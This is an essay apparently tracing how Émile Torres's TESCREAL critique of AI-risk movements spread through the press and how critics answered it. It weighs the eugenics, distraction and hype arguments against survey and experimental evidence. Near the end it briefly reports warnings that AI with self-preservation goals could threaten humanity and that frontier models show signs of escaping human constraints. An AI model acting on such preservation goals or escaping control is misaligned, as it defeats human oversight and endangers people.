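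Troy used the acronym to make his own argument. His subtitle referred to the ideologies "Behind Silicon Valley's Rightward Turn", and he tied them to men's rights groups, Russian nationalism and Vladimir Putin. The Russian connection depends on the C, which stands for cosmism. Gebru and Torres meant Ben Goertzel's modern cosmism, but Troy described the older Russian movement of Nikolai Fyodorov and Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. He then noted that Putin's chief of staff admires another thinker in that tradition, and concluded that it was "difficult not to see" TESCREAL as integral to the Eurasianist worldview, which sets Russia against the liberal West. He offered no evidence that anyone at an AI company took an idea from Eurasianists. Torres distinguishes the original and modern forms of cosmism in a Tribune interview, *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025).

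Troy also names Bankman-Fried alongside Musk as someone voicing views that were merging with right-wing movements, although Bankman-Fried had been one of the Democratic Party's largest public donors. Troy uses such a bundle even though he admits that it "might seem to be dangerously reductive".

Anjana Ahuja stayed much closer to the original in the Financial Times on 10 May. Her column, "We need to examine the beliefs of today's tech luminaries", named Torres as a source and described them as a critic who had left the movements. She reported Torres's argument that a race to AGI would produce systems that harm marginalized groups and concentrate power. She also discussed Musk and Peter Thiel, but as people with an interest in the technology, and she asked the same question as Gebru and Torres: what do the people who build or pay for AI believe? Of the early pieces, hers is the best evidence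 that Torres influenced the mainstream debate, because she passed on an argument as well as the word.

Interviewers meanwhile let Torres make the case directly. Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023) introduced Torres as a recently prominent critic, though the magazine itself had published the first essay. Menhard interviewed Torres for the German site netzpolitik.org in *An odd and peculiar ideology*, asking about longtermism's influence on Musk and Jaan Tallinn. In July Andrew Anthony profiled Torres in the Observer and called them longtermism's "most vehement critic". These pieces show that Torres was in demand, though not necessarily that the interviewers accepted Torres's argument.

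The news agency AFP probably spread the criticism most widely, since newspapers around the world print its reports. The Taipei Times (2023) printed a long version of one report on 29 August, and Hürriyet Daily News in Turkey printed a shorter version as *The fight over a 'dangerous' ideology shaping AI debate*, so the two count as one source. Torres is the main interviewee, and the word "dangerous" in the headline comes from Torres. AFP never uses the acronym TESCREAL. Torres instead repeats the 2021 argument about utopian ends and the means they could justify.

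Torres also says in the report that some people who warn of extinction, including Yudkowsky, are sincere, but that profit drives much of the debate. Torres says an apocalypse is "just so much more sensational and captivating" than Kenyan workers earning $1.32 an hour. This is a criticism of AI hype, or exaggerated claims about AI, including claims of danger that make it seem more powerful than it is. The report omits that Torres had written an article for The Washington Post a year earlier on how AI could accidentally wipe out humanity.

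AFP presented the dispute as a fight but interviewed only one side. It represented the other side only with a tweet that Yudkowsky had deleted and Bostrom's apology for racist posts from the 1990s. AFP also turned Torres's worry about where longtermist reasoning could lead into a statement of fact about all longtermists, writing that they are "bound to oppose" a potentially deadly superintelligence "no matter the consequences". It also put Bostrom in charge of the Future of Life Institute "at the University of Oxford", confusing his Future of Humanity Institute with a separate organisation.

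### From laboratories to billionaires

In July 2023, at an event for Truthdig, Gebru and Torres presented the acronym TESCREAL as a way to understand the race to build AGI. By December the novelist Charles Stross was using it more broadly, to describe the ideology of tech billionaires. His Scientific American article, *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction*, credits Gebru and Torres with a warning about "the ideology driving these wealthy entrepreneurs". In a talk quoted in *…ever wonder why the 21st century feels like we’re living*, he called TESCREAL "a political ideology common among silicon valley billionaires of a certain age".

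Stross names five men: Musk, who wants to colonize Mars; Jeff Bezos, who prefers giant orbital habitats; Thiel, who funds research on AI and life extension; Mark Zuckerberg, who spent $10 billion on a virtual world drawn from a Neal Stephenson novel; and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who published a manifesto for unregulated technology. At least Musk and Thiel had documented links to the movements Gebru and Torres describe. Stross gives no such link for Bezos or Zuckerberg, and seems to include them because their expensive projects resemble science fiction.

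Stross also gives a different history, tracing the ideology through Ayn Rand and the magazine editors Hugo Gernsback and John W. Campbell, the last of whom he calls racist, sexist and a red-baiter. Like Troy, he uses Russian cosmism for the C. Some of this overlaps with the First Monday argument, since eugenics was common in the science fiction he describes. But Gebru and Torres use the ideology to explain why people want AGI, while Stross sees it mainly as "an appealing justification for self-enrichment", which would suit a billionaire who already wanted money and rockets.

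Stross says that novelists like him write to entertain and get the future right only by accident. His article is an opinion piece that works as a warning that rich men can mistake novels for plans, but it is weak evidence about seven philosophical movements. For instance, he writes that effective altruism discounts the relief of present suffering, though the movement began with a focus on global poverty and still funds work to reduce it.

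The economist Noah Smith wrote in Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction* that the idea that the rich misread dystopias was worth taking seriously, but he thought Stross had drifted from it into a very different argument. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, replied in January 2024 with "Billionaires Dreaming Of a Sci-Fi Future Is a Good Thing", arguing that the men Stross attacked had done a great deal to advance society.

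Pethokoukis's example of cheaper rockets is a fair answer to Stross, who had called science fiction's influence on these billionaires bad news for everyone. But cheaper rockets have no bearing on whether transhumanism led people to found AI laboratories, or whether anyone can test an AGI for safety. The debate had also changed since two years earlier, when Torres's opponents were philosophers and effective altruists arguing about the value of future people. Pethokoukis, a defender of free enterprise, and Stross, a novelist, were arguing about whether billionaires are good for the world, and Torres's work had little to do with either man's case.

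Torres's criticism played only a small part in Gil Duran's February 2024 New Republic article, *The Tech Plutocrats Dreaming of a Right-Wing San Francisco*. The article is about Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, who had posted a drunken death wish against seven members of the city's governing board. Tan and his allies had promised up to $15 million for local races. Duran says they wanted more police funding, jail for homeless drug users and mass video surveillance. He credits Torres and Gebru in one sentence with naming "the stack of esoteric beliefs behind the new tech ideology".

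Nothing else in the article depends on that sentence. A city politician could want every policy on the list without having heard of the singularity. Duran also offers alternative names, including Adrienne LaFrance's "authoritarian technocracy" and Andreessen's preferred "techno-optimism", and writes that there is "no debate about whether this ideology exists", only about its name. That conclusion was too quick, because if several names fit equally well, the writer hasn't yet said what the beliefs are or who holds them.

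Duran told KQED in 2026 that he became interested in the subject through San Francisco politics, when he noticed a right-wing edge in what the investors behind the city's recall campaigns were saying. He then learned from a local activist's posts about the "network state", a plan for privately governed communities that Tan had mentioned. His criticism is independent of Torres's, though his reporting includes one credited term.

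### What the label gained and lost

The acronym continued to spread in 2024, and some writers kept its older meaning. In Prospect that January, Ethan Zuckerman applied it to both camps in the AI debate, those who want to speed up AI development and those who fear doom. He argued that focusing on their distant goals lets people excuse present racial inequity and environmental damage. In August, Lorraine Redaud introduced it to readers of the French satirical weekly Charlie Hebdo as a futurist ideology spreading among Silicon Valley's elites. The same month, Benjamin Svetkey used it in The Hollywood Reporter's coverage of the American election, in connection with Thiel and other technology executives who supported Donald Trump.

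Gebru and Torres have themselves used the term in this wider sense, saying that Trump's 2024 campaign and second presidency support TESCREAL ideals, mainly because of his alliance with Musk. Journalists are therefore only partly responsible for the political meaning. It also developed quickly, since Troy had put it in a subtitle in May 2023.

The label reached readers who would never have read a paper on AGI, and it gave political reporters a reason to ask what rich donors believe as well as what they want to buy. Even Brennan, who thinks the concept is a bungle, says it is most useful for pointing out the philosophy behind many conversations in Silicon Valley. Musk's plans for Mars do make more sense if you know that he thinks about humanity's survival over very long periods.

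The term TESCREAL lost much of its power to explain when it became a label for the politics of billionaires. The original thesis can be checked, because if these ideologies drive the race to AGI, the founders and early funders of the laboratories should have held them before the race began. It is hard to say what would show that the looser label doesn't fit someone. *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?*, a defence of the term posted on the rationalist forum LessWrong, accepts that the people it describes may reasonably dislike being called TESCREALists, but argues that this "doesn't change the fact that they are". A reader replied that one could say the same of any slur.

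The political use also groups people who disagree about regulation. Many effective altruists want governments to restrain AI companies, while Andreessen wants the companies left alone. Gebru and Torres had a reason to group them, since they were asking why people build AGI. But the grouping doesn't help a reader who wants to know which donors oppose regulation or voted for Trump.

"Tech right" better describes the rightward move of Musk, Andreessen and the investor David Sacks, all of whom backed Trump in 2024. According to RealClearBooks' *The First Tech Right* (2025), the writer Richard Hanania seems to have coined the term for this move in 2023. It identifies the direction of their politics without implying where their ideas came from, and it excludes the effective altruists, most of whom did not move with them.

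The term TESCREAL is still in use. While reading about Thiel, a blogger on the religion site Patheos learned the word from Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who writes on the ethics of technology, and looked it up on Wikipedia. In March 2026 the blogger wrote *TESCREAL: The Ideology of the Tech Titans*, which explains that fear of human extinction ties the seven philosophies together, whereas Gebru and Torres had linked them mainly by their descent from eugenics.

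## Whether the influence clarified or distorted debate about AI risk

Torres gave a large audience an account of who worries about AI and why. Several critics think this account is wrong and made people worse at judging the dangers.

### Whether the seven movements belong together

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh were early critics of the TESCREAL acronym. Their June 2023 essay, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", accused its promoters of imagining a toxic bundle of philosophies pushed by "a cabal of Silicon Valley elites". Hughes runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank for left-leaning futurists, so he was defending some of the philosophies but not the billionaires. He and Sennesh shared some of the criticism of those elites, but argued that each philosophy also has a progressive wing, which the bundle leaves out, and that some of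 the philosophies contradict one another. They were still making this case in 2025, on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times*.

The TESCREAL argument relies mostly on things people did openly, such as joining the same mailing lists and funding one another's institutes, so for the most part it is not a conspiracy theory. But Torres has sometimes invited that charge. Torres (2026) wrote in *AI Safety, Explained* that AI safety had gone mainstream thanks to "what appears to be a coordinated effort" to publicize Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Even if the effort was coordinated, it was a publicity campaign, and most advocacy groups run those. Brennan makes the same point about things Torres has held against these movements, including fundraising, advising people on how to talk to journalists, and taking part in government.

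Much of the disagreement goes away once one specifies whether the seven movements are supposed to share members, a history or a doctrine, since the evidence for each is very different.

The TESCREAL ideologies plainly share members, at least among their leaders. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky each fit most of the labels in the acronym. The overlap doesn't extend to those below the leaders, and Brennan notes that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these ideas.

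The evidence for a shared history is also fairly strong. *The AI Doomers*, a podcast episode sympathetic to Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares, traces the fear of superintelligence back to the Extropians. Sam Altman has said that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). Cosmism fits least well. Brennan calls it a near-synonym for extropianism, and Oliver Habryka of the rationalist forum LessWrong has joked that he has never met a cosmist but is apparently great friends with them.

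Seth Lazar, a philosopher of machine intelligence at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that TESCREAL "is highly polemical" and ignores the many strands in the history of AI that don't fit. One example is I. J. Good's 1965 description of an intelligence explosion, which came long before anyone called themselves an Extropian. Lazar also blamed the lack of "serious intellectual engagement" with the idea on Gebru and Torres, who he said use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. This is hard to check, since scholars who stayed away for that reason leave no record of it.

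Torres answered that the concept is "relatively new", that people use it with "growing frequency", and that whether it is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder". They added that the movement is so dangerous and powerful that people have good reason to be upset. None of this addresses the missing strands. Growing use shows that people find the term useful, but they could do so even if the history behind it were lopsided.

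The claim about doctrine is the weakest of the three, and Torres has increasingly emphasized it. In a post quoted in Torres (2026), *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, they define TESCREAL as "just a name for the dominant, orthodox Silicon Valley worldview", and a TESCREAList as someone who accepts it. By that definition, socializing with people who hold this worldview is not enough to make someone a TESCREAList.

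Brennan objects that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths, but Brennan grants that both assume human minds aren't unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look very alike to a medieval peasant. A name for these shared assumptions is of some use to an outsider. But many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan describes people who work on preventing engineered pandemics while giving a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets, and others who accept one strange conclusion but reject the next and can't explain why.

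Torres told Religion News Service that the disputes between effective altruists and effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, are family disputes. On this view, the two groups disagree about timing but share the goal of "a sprawling, multigalactic civilization". Brennan replied that Andreessen expects AI to matter in the way the internet did, while safety advocates expect it to kill everyone or to rebuild the solar system. That reply is hard to reconcile with Brennan's essay, which had listed the belief that the future will soon get very strange among the things Andreessen and Yudkowsky share. If the later description is right, the two have less in common than Brennan first said.

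The TESCREAL grouping clarified where a small and influential set of people got their ideas, but it misleads readers when a writer uses it to infer someone's beliefs from their associates.

### When the eugenics claim matters

Even if Gebru and Torres are right that the TESCREAL bundle descends from eugenics, it's not obvious what follows. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also gave statisticians the idea of correlation, and they don't reject correlation because of its origin. A belief's origin can count against it if people hold the belief only because they inherited it, or if the old assumption is still part of it.

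Neither applies to the claim that a machine much smarter than us could escape our control. The arguments for and against it are about computers, and Torres accepts a version of the claim.

The hope that posthumans will replace us is different, because the assumption people object to in eugenics, that some kinds of children are better to have than others, is part of the view itself. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Torres quotes Yudkowsky wondering aloud whether it would be ethical to have human children once transhuman ones were possible. Yudkowsky compares it to deliberately having "a very crippled child". He would let existing adults refuse "brain upgrades", so he is not proposing to force anyone. Still, a critic can object to the comparison without tracing the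 view's history back to eugenics.

Torres calls this outlook "digital eugenics" and says that its adherents would accept human extinction. The evidence is a remark by Yudkowsky that he would trade all of humanity for superintelligences that care about each other and have fun, if that were the only reliable way to get them. He added that this is not the trade-off we face. Torres reports this qualification but writes a few paragraphs later that Yudkowsky would "even sacrifice" everyone to bring about utopia. Torres had treated Jaan Tallinn's condition about runaway climate change in the same way four years earlier.

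Brennan told Religion News Service that Yudkowsky is "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met". That description and "pro-extinction" can both be accurate, because Brennan and Torres use "extinction" differently. Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no posthuman descendants. If everyone alive chose to upload their mind to a computer, Torres would say that humanity had gone extinct, and Brennan would say that everyone had survived. They disagree about what makes someone the same person. Calling Yudkowsky "pro-extinction" assumes an answer to that question without arguing for it, and most readers will take the phrase to mean that he wants people to die.

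A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, treats Torres's side the same way, inventing an acronym for the critics and tracing their outlook from Catholic and royalist polemics against Calvinism, through nineteenth-century reactionaries, to the environmental activism of the 1990s. An environmentalist would dismiss this history as irrelevant, and a transhumanist can dismiss the link to Galton for the same reason. The parallel is incomplete, since Gebru and Torres also say that the old prejudices persist today. But that claim depends on what people in these movements now say and do, and would be just as strong without the link to Galton.

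In *Views on AI aren't binary*, first released in December 2023, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) recommend separating good ideas from bad ones. They borrow John Rawls's distinction between a broad concept that nearly everyone accepts and the particular conceptions people have of it. Someone can want safe AI and reject the conception of safety as a step towards a posthuman future.

The history is more useful for politics. Bristow and colleagues report the criticism that safety researchers are mostly highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds, who may not notice harms to other people. If such a group also has a record of tolerating ugly remarks about race and intelligence, a government has a good reason to seek other advisers as well, though it would still have to judge the group's arguments.

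### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Torres was one of many people who argued that talk of AI doomsday distracts from present risks. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged everyone to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* examines this demand at length. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The committee did not, however, rule out catastrophe.

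*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and finds each step weak. One step is that such talk increases hype and investment. Investment and fear did rise together, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both. Even if the talk did bring in money, critics would still need to show that the money drew attention away from present harms.

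The effect on public attention is the easiest part of this question to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter.

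The frightening headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They didn't lower ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, and in the first study they raised them by 0.18. Across all groups, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms were more likely.

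One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of hypotheses (adjusted p = 0.051). In the larger third study, the same measure rose slightly, which could easily be due to chance. The paper's title is therefore a little stronger than its results justify, since they show no consistent distraction. But anyone who claims that headlines about doom make ordinary people care less about bias or lost jobs has to explain these experiments.

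The experiments on individuals don't show whether funders or legislators are distracted. A person can easily worry about two things at once, but a committee has limited hearing time and a foundation has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this reservation and sets the experiments beside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Establishing distraction at that level would require showing that particular money or hearing time would otherwise have gone to present harms, which Torres's version of the charge assumes but does not show.

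A related complaint is that critics like Torres forced the debate into two camps. In the caricature Bristow and colleagues describe, an "Ethics" camp cares about present injustice and thinks the technology is overhyped, while an "Alignment" camp cares about extinction and owes its ideas to effective altruism. They list the TESCREAL argument among the Ethics camp's attacks on the other side's integrity, and report the reply that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people trying to prevent it believe. They say the two groups actually support many of the same policies and both doubt that companies take responsibility seriously. Many other people, including open-source developers and security professionals, fit neither camp.

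Torres didn't create the division. Bristow and colleagues say the tensions had existed for years, and that press coverage, open letters and social media made them more visible. The TESCREAL acronym doesn't match that division, since it groups people who fear AI with people who want to speed up its development. But it did make cooperation harder, because telling colleagues that their field comes from eugenics is a more serious charge than telling them they have the wrong priorities.

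### What Torres believes about AI danger

Torres is hostile to "doomers" but has never held that the danger from AI is imaginary, though many readers assume so. On 31 August 2022, Torres warned in The Washington Post that a superintelligence could wipe out humanity by accident, and urged governments to shut down the projects trying to build one. The Good Future Project's *How AI could accidentally extinguish humankind* (2022) reposted a passage in which Torres recalls how confidently people have dismissed technologies that soon arrived. For example, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called atomic power "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilard worked out the nuclear chain reaction.

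Three years later, Torres (2025) sounded less sure in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, a journal article on why such an extinction would be bad. Torres professed there to be "quite skeptical of the 'AI doomer' stance" and declined to endorse the arguments behind it. But Torres sounded more sure in the Truthdig review, agreeing with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence "would probably annihilate everyone on Earth by default". Yudkowsky and Soares think that controlling such a machine is possible in principle. Torres sees no reason to believe this, calls annihilation "the inevitable outcome" if anyone ever builds one, and wants a permanent ban.

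The two texts are consistent if the scepticism is about timing, since the review adds that we are nowhere near superintelligence. Torres would then believe that superintelligence is far off but would be fatal, which would make them more pessimistic about its consequences than the people they criticize, and much less worried that it will arrive soon.

Torres's position had hardened by 2026. Torres told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the race to AGI would leave our species "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026), Torres accused AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the public's consent.

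Those who cite Torres often report only part of this. Tangermann, in *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*, summarized the Washington Post article under a headline that turned a possibility into a likelihood. AFP's 2023 report made the opposite mistake by leaving that article out. People tend to get the idea of replacement right. An article that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted correctly reports Torres's argument that many technology leaders want digital beings to succeed us. When Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a success for a "biological bootloader", the AI researcher Gary Marcus called it terrifying and credited Torres with having long warned of it, in an exchange reproduced by Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*

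Brennan, a hostile reader, noticed the call for a moratorium and asked how Torres would enforce it. Torres condemns Yudkowsky for supporting a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that build dangerous AI. But a permanent worldwide ban also needs a way to deal with a country that ignores it. The Truthdig review calls for the ban and repeats the condemnation without proposing one.

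Brennan goes too far in concluding that Torres's criticism comes from "a complete rejection of technological progress". Torres did write in 2021 that we should slow or completely halt innovation, and Brennan is right that premature babies and people on ventilators would die if anyone took that literally. But Torres and Gebru had published a paper recommending well-defined AI tools before Brennan's essay appeared, which someone who rejected all technology would not do.

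### Motives and hype

Brennan also argues that the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is factual. Someone who thinks AI might kill us within thirty years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about the climate, whatever either thinks of future generations. This argument understates how much philosophy affects what people count as a disaster, but it is largely right about AI, because Torres accepts much of the worst case. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how fast the technology is improving.

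Criticism of motives can't show whether warnings about AI risk are correct. Bristow and colleagues give a good list of what companies gain when people talk about extinction: their products seem powerful, investors and recruits take notice, and regulators think about hypothetical machines instead of copyright or surveillance. A company whose product really is dangerous could gain all of these things too. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) complains that many journalists who interview Bostrom or Soares know little about the worldview behind their warnings. Readers would benefit from knowing about that worldview, as they benefit from knowing who owns shares, but they would still need to know whether the warnings are correct.

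The claim that AGI is hype has to be judged against the evidence, which changed a great deal in 2026. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5 percent, which made talk of AI replacing skilled workers seem far-fetched. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" that its new model had scored 41.3 percent.

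The model still fails on most of the projects and isn't superintelligent. But critics who called language models "spicy autocorrect", a phrase Bristow and colleagues record, were wrong about what they would soon be able to do. Evidence on this subject goes out of date quickly. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) tested the case for a lethal superintelligence against the record of 2023 to 2025, which ends before nearly all of this rise.

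Torres's own claim that we aren't "anywhere close" is about superintelligence, so the index doesn't refute it, although the index does remove the easiest reason for believing it. The 2025 journal article dismisses AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how superintelligence might arrive and end in catastrophe, as "mostly sci-fi speculation", on the ground that every added detail makes a story less probable. That is correct about the scenario as a whole, but its central idea, that progress will be very fast, could be true even if every detail were wrong.

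Torres and Gebru's engineering argument, that a system with no defined purpose is difficult to test, has held up much better. This difficulty matters more when the system can do two-fifths of the freelance jobs it receives. The argument doesn't depend on AI being weak, but some critics combined it with the claim that AI is mostly hype, which linked their best point to the one most likely to become outdated.

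Fear of extinction has also spread well beyond the seven movements. In *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Yoshua Bengio, who made his name in neural networks, had warned that hyperintelligent machines with their own "preservation goals" could threaten humanity within ten years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 international experts, whose average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5 percent. Catastrophic harm includes more than extinction, however, and some of the experts may belong to the movements Torres describes.

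In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The idea may well have reached Beijing from Bostrom's books, and the party has its own reasons to want control over AI, but a wish to become posthuman and settle the galaxy is unlikely to explain the party's alarm.
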